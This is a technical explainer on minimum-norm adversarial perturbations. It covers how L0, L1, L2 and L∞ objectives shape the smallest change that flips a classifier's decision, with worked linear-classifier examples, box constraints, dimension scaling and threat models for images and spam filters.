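# Linear and quadratic objectives in adversarial attacks, and the size of the smallest perturbation

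## What a minimal perturbation is and how its size is measured

An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an input that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. The input can be a photograph, a piece of malware or a recording of speech, and the change can be too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed this effect in deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They added faint noise to photographs that a network had recognised correctly, and the network then labelled every altered picture in their illustration an ostrich.

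Attackers want small changes because people notice large ones. Testers look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification because its size shows how robust the classifier is at that input. Both need a measure of size, such as the sum of the absolute changes, which gives the attack a linear objective and tends to produce a few large alterations, or the sum of the squared changes, which gives a quadratic objective and tends to produce many slight ones.

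### The classifier and its margin

The input is a list x of d numbers. Each colour image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d is 3,072. These values are usually scaled to between 0 and 1. The classifier turns x into one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Neural networks usually convert these raw scores (the logits) into probabilities with the softmax function, which keeps them in the same order and so does not change the decision.

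The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, use this difference to decide whether an attack has succeeded. Suppose a picture of a cat gets 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for fox. The margin is 2. Now add a perturbation δ, a list of d changes, so that the network receives x + δ. If the scores become 3.9, 4.1 and 1.2, the margin is −0.2 and the network answers "dog". The decision changes when the margin reaches zero. (At exactly zero two classes tie. Whether a tie counts as an error makes no practical difference to the size.)

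This was an untargeted attack, in which any wrong answer will do. A targeted attack chooses a specific wrong answer, such as fox, and has to make it score higher than both cat and dog. The smallest untargeted perturbation is the smallest one over all possible targets, so the smallest perturbation for any given target is at least as large. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, therefore give separate results for the easiest target, a random target and the hardest one. They also mention that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, the easiest-target attack needs no change on the remaining 20% of inputs, which matters when perturbation sizes are averaged.

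### Four norms

A norm turns the list δ into a single number. Four norms are most common in this literature, and two short example perturbations show how their results differ.

| Norm | What it computes | (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of changed coordinates | 2 | 4 |
| L1 | sum of absolute changes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.5 | 0.4 |
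| L∞ | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The first perturbation is smaller under L0 and L1, while the second is smaller under L2 and L∞. If both fool the classifier, which one counts as the smaller perturbation depends on the norm.

L0 is called a norm but isn't strictly one, since doubling every change leaves the count the same. Carlini and Wagner count changed pixels, so a pixel counts once even if all three of its colour values change. Counting coordinates instead can give a number up to three times as large.

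Of the other three norms, L∞ is always at most L2, and L2 is always at most L1. A limit of ε on L∞ therefore permits every perturbation that the same limit on L2 or L1 permits, and others too. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) gives this as the reason many studies adopt L∞. In practice, researchers choose very different limits for each norm. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, use 12 for L1 and list 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 (about 0.03) for L∞ as standard. The larger limit for L1 does not indicate that the attacker is allowed more, because a perturbation's L1 norm is never smaller than its L2 or L∞ norm.

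Differences in scaling also make reported sizes harder to compare. Szegedy and colleagues divide the sum of squares by the number of pixels before taking the square root. Their handwritten digits have 784 pixels, so their figures are the L2 size divided by 28. The average minimum distortion of 0.058 they report for one small network is an L2 size of about 1.6.

### Two ways to pose the problem

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest δ that changes the decision:

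> minimise ‖δ‖ subject to margin(x + δ) ≤ 0 and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every coordinate i.

Here ‖δ‖ stands for whichever norm the attacker has chosen. A fixed-budget attack sets a limit ε on the size and does as much damage as it can within it:

> maximise loss(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every coordinate i.

The loss is a number that grows as the classifier does worse. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) sorts attacks into these same two families.

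The last condition in both problems is the box constraint, which keeps x + δ a valid input, since no pixel can be brighter than white or darker than black. Drawings of norm balls (the set of all δ with size at most ε) often leave it out, which is a serious omission for L1. An L1 ball of radius 12 contains a perturbation that changes one pixel value by 12, but the box constraint lets no pixel value change by more than 1. A valid perturbation of L1 size 12 therefore has to change at least 12 coordinates, and usually more, because most pixels don't start at an extreme. Croce and Hein showed that earlier L1 attacks handled the box only approximately, could not reach parts of the permitted region, and performed worse as a result.

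The fixed-budget problem is easier to solve than the minimum-norm problem. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) explains that both constraints in the fixed-budget problem apply directly to δ, so an algorithm can take a step that raises the loss and then move δ back to the nearest permitted point. The minimum-norm problem constrains the model's prediction, and there is no such simple correction when a step violates that constraint.

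The harder problem of finding the smallest perturbation can be solved by repeating the easier fixed-budget problem at different values of ε. This works because a larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so if a perturbation of size 0.3 succeeds, it is also available at every budget above 0.3. If an attack on a correctly classified input succeeds at a budget of 1, the search next tries 0.5. If that succeeds, the minimum is at most 0.5 and the search tries 0.25; if it fails, the search tries 0.75. Ten halvings narrow the interval containing the minimum to less than 0.001. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, note that a solver able to certify a fixed budget can find minimum sizes this way. Pintor and colleagues instead adjust ε within a single run, lowering it after a success and raising it after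 a failure.

The halving argument needs a fixed-budget solver that always finds a perturbation when one exists. If the solver misses one at 0.5, the search moves upward and returns too large a size. Another problem is that Rony and colleagues write the fixed-budget problem as minimizing the probability of the true class, but with three or more classes, the input that minimizes it may still be classified correctly. For example, the classifier is right when the true class has probability 0.40 and the other two have 0.30 each, but wrong when the true class has 0.45 and another class has 0.55. Using the negative of the margin as the loss removes this problem.

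Converting in the other direction, from minimal sizes to accuracy at a given ε, takes less computation. Once an attacker has a minimal size for every test input, the fraction of sizes above any ε is the classifier's accuracy under attack at that ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue for reporting the whole curve of accuracy against ε, because the curves of two models can cross. When they moved ε away from the customary L2 value on CIFAR-10, 17 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking.

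### Linear, quadratic and mixed-integer programs

Both problems above are optimisation problems, also called programs. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* describes such a problem as having variables to choose, an objective to minimise, and constraints to satisfy. A solution has the smallest objective value among all choices that satisfy the constraints.

In a linear program, the objective and the constraints are all weighted sums of the variables. A classic example is finding the cheapest diet that supplies enough protein and iron, where the total cost is the sum of each food's price times its quantity. A quadratic program keeps the linear constraints but allows squares and products of variables in the objective. If that objective is convex (bowl-shaped), every local minimum is also a global minimum. Boyd and Vandenberghe count linear and convex quadratic programs among the problems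 that people can solve "reliably and efficiently". When they ask whether optimisation problems in general can be solved, they answer "generally, no".

A mixed-integer program requires some of its variables to be whole numbers, often just 0 or 1. The solver tries combinations of values for these variables, solves an ordinary linear or quadratic program for each combination it can't rule out, and discards groups of combinations that can't beat the best answer so far. In the worst case, the solving time grows exponentially with the number of 0-or-1 variables. Programs that represent neural networks need these variables because of the ReLU, a common unit that outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Each ReLU that could be in either state gets a 0-or-1 variable to indicate which state it is in.

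The L1 size isn't a weighted sum of the δᵢ, because it uses their absolute values. Tjeng and colleagues use a standard trick to remove the absolute values. They give each coordinate an auxiliary variable tᵢ, require tᵢ ≥ δᵢ and tᵢ ≥ −δᵢ, and minimise the sum of the tᵢ. Both conditions are linear, and together they make tᵢ at least |δᵢ|. A larger tᵢ would only increase the sum, so at the minimum each tᵢ equals |δᵢ|. For δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0), the auxiliary variables are 0.3, 0.4, 0 and 0, and their sum is 0.7, the L1 size.

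Minimising the L∞ norm takes a single auxiliary variable t, which is minimised subject to t ≥ δᵢ and t ≥ −δᵢ for every i. In the example, the minimum is t = 0.4. For a CIFAR-10 image, the L1 and L∞ versions each add 6,144 constraints, but the L1 version adds 3,072 variables and the L∞ version adds only one.

The L2 norm needs no auxiliary variables, but it must be squared because the square root in its definition makes it neither linear nor quadratic. The objective becomes the sum of the δᵢ². Squaring preserves the order of non-negative numbers, so the same δ minimizes both the norm and its square. In the example, the objective value is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, and its square root is the perturbation's size, 0.5.

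L0 fits neither the linear nor the quadratic form. With pixel values between 0 and 1, one can count changes by giving each coordinate a binary variable that must be 1 if the coordinate changes, but this makes the problem mixed-integer even for a very simple classifier. This is one reason L1 is often used in place of L0. The New York University lecture notes *Convex optimization* justify the substitution geometrically. The L1 ball of radius 1 is the convex hull of all vectors with a single non-zero entry no larger than 1 in absolute value.

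A linear objective makes the whole problem linear only if the margin constraint is linear too. This holds when every score is a weighted sum of the inputs, and each possible wrong class then gives one linear program (for L1 and L∞) or one quadratic program (for L2). In a ReLU network, each ReLU can be on or off, so the same objectives lead to mixed-integer linear and mixed-integer quadratic programs. Other networks may have no exact program of either kind.

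### Linear or quadratic in what?

So far, "linear" and "quadratic" have described the size that an attack minimises. They can also describe an approximation of the loss that an attack maximises. A linear approximation treats the loss as having a constant slope around x, so each unit of change in a given coordinate adds the same amount to the loss. A quadratic approximation also includes curvature.

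The choice of loss model is independent of the choice of how to measure the perturbation's size. Croce and Hein work out the best step for a linear loss model under an L2 limit, which combines a linear loss with a quadratic measure of size. The fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, pairs a linear loss model with an L∞ limit. The "quadratic" in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* also describes the loss, not how the attack measures δ.

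This section focuses on the size objective because it defines what "minimal" means. A loss model can predict the minimum size before it is computed. For example, if the margin is 2 and, under a linear model, falls by at most 4 per unit of L2 change, the decision should flip at a size of about 0.5. Pintor and colleagues use this kind of estimate to set their budget until their attack first succeeds. The slope must be measured in the dual of the norm used for the perturbation. If the slope changes along the way, the prediction will be off, but the definition of the minimum stays the same.

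### Upper and lower bounds

Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that finding the exact minimum is hard in general, so they used an approximation. Almost everyone since has done the same on large networks, so it matters what an approximate answer proves.

A successful attack proves an upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. If some δ of L2 size 0.5 changes it, the minimum is at most 0.5 and may be much smaller. A certificate proves a lower bound by guaranteeing mathematically that no perturbation up to some size, say 0.2, changes the decision. Together, these two results place the minimum between 0.2 and 0.5. The minimum is known exactly only when the two bounds are equal. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) remark in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that any attack method easily gives an upper bound, while lower bounds are hard to obtain.

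A failed attack gives no bound on the size of the smallest perturbation, because the attack may have missed a perturbation that exists. Tjeng and colleagues tested a network for handwritten digits with an L∞ limit of 0.4. A strong gradient attack produced errors on 39.22% of the test images, while their exact solver produced errors on 48.98%, so the attack missed an existing perturbation within the limit for nearly one image in ten.

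Certificates, by contrast, underestimate the smallest perturbation. On small digit networks, again under L∞, the best certified lower bound that Tjeng and colleagues compared was less than half of the true minimum. At that ratio, a network that withstands changes of up to 0.1 would get a certificate for less than 0.05.

Some published scores look like certificates but only estimate a lower bound on the size of the smallest perturbation. Weng and colleagues derive a true lower bound from the steepest slope of the margin near the input, but on a large network they can only estimate that slope by sampling. If the sample misses the steepest point, the score can exceed the true minimum and so fail to be a lower bound.

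## The smallest perturbation of a linear classifier under each objective

For a linear classifier, the upper and lower bounds are equal, and a formula gives the exact size of the smallest perturbation. Each class's score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so the margin between two classes is too. If w is the vector of the margin's weights, a perturbation δ changes the margin by w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_dδ_d, whatever the input. To reduce a margin of m to zero, the attacker needs the smallest δ for which w·δ = −m.

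For example, a classifier has four features, weights (4, 2, 2, 1) and a margin of 2. Lowering the first feature by 0.1 lowers the margin by 0.4, while the same change to the fourth feature lowers it by only 0.1. The attacker has to lower the margin by 2 in total. For now, each feature can take any value.

### The margin divided by the dual norm

Under L1, two short steps limit how much a perturbation can achieve:

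> |w·δ| ≤ |w₁||δ₁| + … + |w_d||δ_d| ≤ (largest |wᵢ|) × (|δ₁| + … + |δ_d|)

The first inequality ignores any cancellation between features, and the second replaces every weight with the largest one. In the example, the left side has to be 2 and the largest weight is 4, so the L1 size is at least 0.5. The perturbation (−0.5, 0, 0, 0) has that size and lowers the margin by 2, so 0.5 is the minimum.

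Hölder's inequality extends this argument to the other norms:

> |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q × ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The q-norm is the dual of the p-norm. The dual of L1 is L∞, the dual of L∞ is L1, and L2 is its own dual. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines the dual norm of w as the largest value that |w·δ| can reach when δ has size at most 1, which is exactly what an attacker cares about. Since |w·δ| has to equal m, dividing both sides by the dual norm gives

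> smallest ‖δ‖ = m / (dual norm of w)

Hölder's inequality proves only that the smallest perturbation is at least this large. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) includes a proof that, for every pair p and q, some δ attains this bound. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derive a lower bound for classifiers in general and note that linear classifiers attain it. The geometry is older than the study of adversarial examples in neural networks. Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, used a closed form for projecting a point onto a plane in any norm, in order to fit planes that separate two sets of points.

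For L2, the norm of the weights is √(16 + 4 + 4 + 1) = 5, so the minimal size is 2/5 = 0.4. Only a δ that points straight along the weights reaches this bound:

> δ = −(m / ‖w‖₂²) w = −0.08 × (4, 2, 2, 1) = (−0.32, −0.16, −0.16, −0.08)

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes the smallest Euclidean perturbation for a linear classifier as the orthogonal projection of the input onto the decision boundary, which is the shortest path from a point to a plane.

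For L∞, the absolute weights add up to 9, so the minimal size is 2/9, or about 0.222. Setting a derivative to zero doesn't work because the L∞ norm isn't differentiable. In the lecture slides *Min-Distance Attacks*, Chan (2020) instead takes the lower bound from Hölder's inequality and tries a perturbation that changes every feature by the same amount, each in its harmful direction. This perturbation reaches the bound, so it is a minimum. In the example, it changes all four features by −0.222.

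| Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 solution (−0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L2 solution (−0.32, −0.16, −0.16, −0.08) | 4 | 0.72 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| L∞ solution (−0.222, −0.222, −0.222, −0.222) | 4 | 0.889 | 0.444 | 0.222 |

Each solution is the smallest under its own norm and larger than necessary under the other two. The L2 solution is 44% larger than necessary in L1. The L1 solution is 25% larger than necessary in L2 and more than twice as large as necessary in L∞. Chan's slides describe the L2 direction as the fastest and the L∞ direction as not optimal, but both claims hold only when distance is measured in L2.

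The solutions also belong to one family. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the minimising perturbation for a general p, which in the present notation is

> δᵢ = −m × sign(wᵢ) × |wᵢ|^(q−1) / ‖w‖_q^q

For p = 2, the exponent q − 1 is 1, and the changes are proportional to the weights. For p = 1.5, the exponent is 2, and the changes are in the ratio 16 : 4 : 4 : 1. For p = 1.1, it is 10, and the first feature changes 1,024 times as much as the second. In the limit p = 1, only the feature with the largest weight changes. As p grows, the exponent approaches zero, and the changes approach equal size.

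In the fixed-budget problem, the most that a budget of ε can lower a linear score is ε times the same dual norm of the weights, according to a lemma in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020). An L2 budget of 0.3 can therefore lower the example's margin by 1.5, to 0.5, and a budget of 0.4 can lower it to zero. For a linear classifier, the solution to either problem can be converted into the solution to the other with one multiplication or division.

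Further restrictions on the attacker can only raise the minimum, so m divided by the dual norm is still a lower bound. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) derives the same bound for features that can take only certain values. The true minimum may be larger in that case, because the δ that attains the bound may not be permitted.

### More than two classes

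When there are several wrong classes, each has its own margin and weights, and so its own boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compute the smallest untargeted perturbation by finding the nearest boundary.

The nearest boundary can depend on the norm. Suppose the four-feature classifier decides between cat, dog and fox, and the example's numbers describe cat against dog. Let cat against fox have weights (3, 3, 3, 3) and a margin of 2.2, so that dog has the second-highest score. The dog boundary is closer under L1 (0.5 against 0.733 for fox), but the fox boundary is closer under L2 (0.367 against 0.4 for dog) and L∞ (0.183 against 0.222). An attacker who always aims at the class with the second-highest score would therefore miss the smallest perturbation under L2 and L∞.

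### Why L1 concentrates the change and L2 spreads it

Under L1, equal changes to a feature add equal amounts to the size of the perturbation, however much that feature has already changed. Changing the first feature by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the size and lowers the margin by 0.4, and the next 0.1 does the same. No other feature lowers the margin as much for the same change, so the attacker has no reason to switch to another feature.

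Under the squared L2 norm, the further a feature has moved, the more each additional unit of change adds to the norm. The first feature has moved by 0.32, so moving it slightly further adds about 0.64 per unit of change. Its weight is 4, so this is 0.16 per unit of margin. The fourth feature has moved by only 0.08, so moving it further adds about 0.16 per unit of change, which is also 0.16 per unit of margin because its weight is 1. At the minimum, the increase per unit of margin is the same for every feature, since otherwise the attacker could reduce the norm by shifting some change from a feature with a higher rate to one with a lower rate. The rates are equal when the changes are proportional to the weights.

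### A cap on each change

Now suppose every feature starts at 0.3 and cannot go below zero. No feature can fall by more than 0.3, which rules out the L1 and L2 solutions above.

Hein and Andriushchenko give an exact procedure for L1. It takes the features in decreasing order of absolute weight and pushes each to its limit until the margin has fallen too far, then trims the last change so that the margin falls by exactly the required amount. In the example, the first feature moves by its full 0.3 and lowers the margin by 1.2. The remaining 0.8 has to come from features with weight 2, which takes a total change of 0.4. The L1 size is 0.7, up from 0.5 without the limits.

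The second and third features have the same weight, so the L1 size is the same however the 0.4 is split between them. The perturbations (−0.3, −0.3, −0.1, 0), (−0.3, −0.1, −0.3, 0) and (−0.3, −0.2, −0.2, 0) all have size 0.7, as does every perturbation between them. A sorting procedure returns one of the first two, depending on which tied feature the sort put first.

The L2 solution hardly moves. Each change is still a multiple of the weight, −λwᵢ, except where that would exceed the limit, in which case the feature stays at the limit. As λ increases from zero, the first feature reaches its limit at λ = 0.075, when the margin has fallen by 1.875. The other three keep moving until λ is about 0.089. The result is roughly (−0.3, −0.178, −0.178, −0.089), with an L2 size of about 0.401. The cap has added 40% to the L1 minimum and about a third of a percent to the L2 minimum. It has no effect at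 all on L∞, because 0.222 is already below 0.3. (L∞ would feel a tighter limit on a single feature. If the first feature could move by only 0.2, the others would each have to move by 0.24.)

Clipping the uncapped solution nearly reaches the decision boundary under L2 but falls well short under L1. For L2, clipping the first change from −0.32 to −0.3 leaves a margin of 0.08. For L1, clipping −0.5 to −0.3 leaves 0.8, which is 40% of the original margin. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) makes the same observation about images: the valid range can practically be ignored for attacks that spread the change, but clipping can ruin a sparse attack. *SparseFool* (2018) addresses this problem by changing one coordinate at a time, starting with the largest weight, and moving on when a coordinate reaches its extreme value.

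Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, replace the clipping in DeepFool with an exact solution of the capped problem, which takes about as long as sorting the features for all three norms. When no solution exists, their algorithm moves to the corner of the box nearest the boundary, which is a reasonable place to continue the search on a neural network. This would happen in the example if the margin were 3, because moving all four features by the full 0.3 lowers it by only 2.7. If the classifier is truly linear, the lack of a solution proves that the input has no adversarial perturbation.

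### Vertices, ties and uniqueness

Linear programming gives a more general account of the sparse L1 solution. Split each change into an increase pᵢ and a decrease nᵢ, neither of them negative, so that δᵢ = pᵢ − nᵢ. The L1 problem without caps becomes

> minimise the sum of all pᵢ + nᵢ, subject to w·(p − n) ≤ −m, pᵢ ≥ 0 and nᵢ ≥ 0

The set of permitted points is bounded by flat faces, and its vertices are the corners where these faces meet. If a linear program of this form has a solution, at least one vertex is a solution, because a linear objective has the same slope everywhere. From a point in the middle of a face, one can therefore move along the face in some direction without increasing the objective until reaching another constraint. Repeating this leads to a vertex.

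With four features there are eight variables, and a vertex is a point where eight independent constraints hold with equality. Only one of these can be the margin constraint, so at least seven have the form pᵢ = 0 or nᵢ = 0. At most one variable is therefore non-zero, so at most one feature changes. The same argument holds for 3,072 features.

Caps on the variables add faces to the permitted set. Each variable can then be at zero, at its cap or in between, and at a vertex at most one is in between. The point (−0.3, −0.3, −0.1, 0) is a vertex because only the third feature has stopped partway. The point (−0.3, −0.2, −0.2, 0) is an optimum but not a vertex, because two features have stopped partway. A solver that moves from vertex to vertex won't return it, but an interior-point solver, which approaches the answer through the middle of the permitted set, may. *Multi-concept adversarial attacks*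 (Belavadi, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2021) uses several linear constraints at once to fool some classifiers while leaving others correct. A vertex can then have one partly changed feature per constraint.

A linear objective does not guarantee a sparse solution. The L∞ problem is also a linear program, but its solution changes every feature by the same magnitude. Its variables are the four feature changes δᵢ and their shared limit t, so five constraints must hold with equality at a vertex. These are the margin constraint and, for each feature, either δᵢ = t or δᵢ = −t. L1 solutions are sparse because the constraints that hold with equality at an L1 vertex keep particular features unchanged.

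The quadratic problem has exactly one solution. If two different perturbations both had the minimal L2 size, their midpoint would satisfy the same linear constraints and caps. It would also have a smaller L2 size, because averaging two different vectors of equal L2 size always gives a smaller one, so the two could not have been minimal. For example, (−0.3, −0.3, −0.1, 0) and (−0.3, −0.1, −0.3, 0) have an L2 size of 0.436, and their midpoint has an L2 size of 0.412. All three have an L1 size of 0.7, so the argument fails for L1 and ties are possible.

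The L2 projection onto each boundary is unique, but the untargeted problem has two solutions if the input is equally far from the dog boundary and the fox boundary.

### When L1 does not change the fewest features

Without caps, an L1 vertex changes one feature, and no successful attack can change fewer. If every feature has the same cap, changing features up to the cap in descending order of weight until the attack succeeds also changes as few as possible, because the k features with the largest weights can shift the classifier's score at least as much as any other k.

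When weights are tied, a solver that does not return a vertex can change more features than necessary. With weights (4, 4, 2, 1) and no caps, (−0.5, 0, 0, 0) and (−0.25, −0.25, 0, 0) both lower the score by 2 and have an L1 size of 0.5, but the second changes two features instead of one.

Unequal caps are a more serious obstacle, and they are common in images, since a nearly black pixel can get much brighter but hardly any darker. If the weights are again (4, 2, 2, 1), but the first feature can fall by only 0.1 while the second can fall by 1, the smallest L1 perturbation is (−0.1, −0.8, 0, 0), with size 0.9. It lowers the first feature to its limit and makes up the rest with the second. The perturbation (0, −1, 0, 0) also succeeds and changes only one feature, though its size is 1. Minimizing L1 size uses the features with the largest weights first. Changing the fewest features instead requires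 using those with the largest product of weight and available room. For one linear constraint, sorting by that product finds the fewest features without a mixed-integer program.

The related operation of soft thresholding, which sets small changes to exactly zero, promotes sparsity in approximate attacks on large networks.

### What happens as the number of features grows

Let all d weights equal a. The largest weight is a, the L2 norm of the weights is a√d, and their sum is ad. The minimal sizes are therefore

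> m/a in L1, m/(a√d) in L2 and m/(ad) in L∞

For m = 2, a = 0.1 and d = 3,072, the number of features in a CIFAR-10 image, the smallest perturbation has size 20 in L1, about 0.36 in L2 and about 0.0065 in L∞. If d quadruples while m and a stay the same, the L1 minimum remains 20, the L2 minimum halves, and the L∞ minimum falls to a quarter.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) bases its explanation of adversarial examples on the L∞ version of this argument. If there are enough features, a tiny change to each can add up to a large change in the score, so even a linear model can be fragile. The paper's example is logistic regression, a linear two-class model, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. An L∞ perturbation of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The fast gradient sign method is exact for this model, so no stronger attack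 exists within that limit.

Random noise of the same size shifts the margin much less, because its effects mostly cancel. In the equal-weights example, 3,072 changes of 0.0065 with random signs typically shift the margin by about 0.04, compared with 2 when every change shifts it in the same direction. A classifier can therefore pass a noise test and still have a very small minimal perturbation.

When all the weights are equal, changing every feature by m/(ad) is a smallest perturbation under all three norms. This includes L1, where all features tie and spreading the change evenly is as good as any other choice. The three formulas therefore give the size of the same perturbation in different norms, and they don't show that the classifier is fragile in L∞ and robust in L1. Under the customary CIFAR-10 limits of 12 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞, the classifier would withstand every L1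 attack and fail under the other two, but this difference would be due to the limits.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proposes increasing the limit on perturbation size with the number of features, d. If the typical change per pixel stays the same, the L1 size of a perturbation grows like d and its L2 size like √d, so the limits should grow at those rates. Vulnerability then scales like ad under every norm. With limits scaled this way, an L∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to about 1.7 in L2 and 96 in L1, far above the usual values.

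The formulas also hold m and a fixed as d grows, but in real classifiers they rarely stay constant. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that networks usually start training with weights of typical size proportional to 1/√d. Substituting this for a makes the L∞ minimum shrink like 1/√d, more slowly than the 1/d that Goodfellow and colleagues' argument implies. The L2 minimum no longer depends on d, and the L1 minimum grows. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the corresponding √d growth in vulnerability for many standard network types at the start of training. In their experiments, this growth persisted after training but faded under strong regularisation, which penalises steep responses to the input.

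Weights can shrink even faster as features are added. If four identical copies replace each pixel and each copy gets a quarter of the original weight, the classifier gives the same scores with four times as many features. Its smallest L∞ perturbation is unchanged, its smallest L2 perturbation doubles, and its smallest L1 perturbation quadruples. Extra features reduce robustness only if the weights do not shrink enough, or the margin does not grow enough, to compensate.

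The data limit how large the margin can be. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that if the average inputs of two classes are close in L2, any linear classifier with a low error rate must have small minimal perturbations. If the averages are far apart, a linear classifier can probably be both accurate and robust. Two problems with the same number of features can therefore permit very different amounts of robustness.

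The effective weights of a neural network vary with the input, which complicates the analysis. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an input and its adversarial counterpart usually lie in different linear pieces of a network, and that the fast gradient sign direction crosses more pieces than a random direction does. The paper treats this as a refutation of the linear explanation. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, however, found that a linear approximation closely predicted the damage from attacks. Both findings can be true, since a path may cross many pieces whose slopes barely differ. The error in the dual-norm formula depends on how much the slope changes on the way to the decision boundary, which the number of crossings does not measure.

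## Choosing the norm that fits the threat model

The four-feature classifier has a minimal perturbation of 0.5, 0.4 or 0.222, depending on the norm. These sizes mean little for security without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, wants and can change, and how difficult each change is. In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) first define the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities for spam and malware, then use the abilities to determine the norm.

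### How the cost of a change grows

Four questions settle most cases.

- Does each further unit of change cost the same, with the costs of different features adding up? Then L1 measures the cost.
- Does the attacker have a limited amount of energy to spread over all coordinates? Then L2 fits.
- Does each coordinate have its own limit, whatever happens to the others? Then L∞ fits.
- Does the attacker pay for access to a coordinate, and nothing for how far it moves? Then L0 fits.

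The norms differ in how much each further change to a feature adds to the measured size of the perturbation. Under L1, every unit of change adds the same amount. Under the squared L2 norm, each unit adds more than the last, so an attacker limited by this norm spreads the change across features. Under L0, changing a feature at all adds 1, and changing it further adds nothing. Under L∞, each feature can change by any amount up to the limit regardless of the others, so the attacker has no reason to leave any useful feature unchanged.

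An attacker may also need to limit both the total change and the change to any one pixel, for example because a pixel that jumps from black to white would reveal the attack. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, model this attacker by adding a cap on each coordinate to an L1 budget. They ran three L1 attacks on ordinary image classifiers, in 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, with progressively lower caps. Every combination kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate at some cap of 32/255 or less. At the lowest cap that met this threshold in each combination, the largest single change fell by a median of 80%, and the effective support (the squared L1 norm divided by the squared L2 norm, roughly the number of coordinates that carry the change) nearly tripled.

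So using an L1 budget doesn't require assuming that attackers need a few glaring changes. However, the finding is about whether attacks succeed within a budget, which was 4 on CIFAR-10, and a cap can considerably raise the size of the smallest successful perturbation without pushing it over that budget. The cap's effect also varied more among networks trained on attacked inputs, so Shirian and colleagues don't recommend one cap for all models.

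### Unequal costs

A plain norm weights every feature equally. Belavadi and colleagues give each feature i its own weight cᵢ and take the norm of the vector of products cᵢδᵢ instead of the norm of δ. This leaves the L1 and L∞ problems linear and the L2 problem quadratic. Features that the attacker cannot change are left out of the problem.

The formula for linear classifiers needs only a small change. If zᵢ = cᵢδᵢ is the amount the attacker spends on feature i, each unit spent there moves the margin by wᵢ/cᵢ. The ratios take the place of the weights:

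> smallest weighted size = m / (dual norm of the list of ratios wᵢ/cᵢ)

If the weights are again (4, 2, 2, 1) and the margin is 2, but changes to the features carry penalties of 8, 1, 2 and 1 per unit, the weight-to-penalty ratios are 0.5, 2, 1 and 1. The first feature has the largest weight but the lowest ratio, so it is now the least efficient one to change. Under weighted L1, the attacker lowers the second feature by 1, for a total penalty of 1. The old solution, lowering the first feature by 0.5, would now have a penalty of 4. Under weighted L2, the ratios have a norm of 2.5, so the minimum penalty is 2/2.5 = 0.8, and the perturbation is (−0.02, −0.64, −0.16, −0.32).

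These weights usually come from someone's judgement, and the minimum is only as accurate as they are. If the second feature's true weight is 4 rather than 1, the L1 attacker changes the third or fourth feature instead, and the minimum weighted perturbation is 2.

A weighted norm treats increases and decreases alike, because δ and −δ always have the same size. Modeling an attacker who can add things but not remove them requires an extra constraint, such as δᵢ ≥ 0, or separate weights for increases and decreases. Both are easy to add to the L1 program, because it already has separate variables for increases and decreases.

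### Spam and malware

The simplest spam filters record only whether certain terms occur in an email. Demontis and colleagues built one with 200 terms, using a public collection of about 25,000 legitimate and 50,000 spam emails. Adding or removing a term switches a feature between 0 and 1, so five edits have an L0, L1 and squared L2 size of 5. L0, L1 and L2 rank all attacks on this filter in the same order, so the choice between them makes no difference. L∞ is useless here because it equals 1 whether an attack makes one edit or two hundred.

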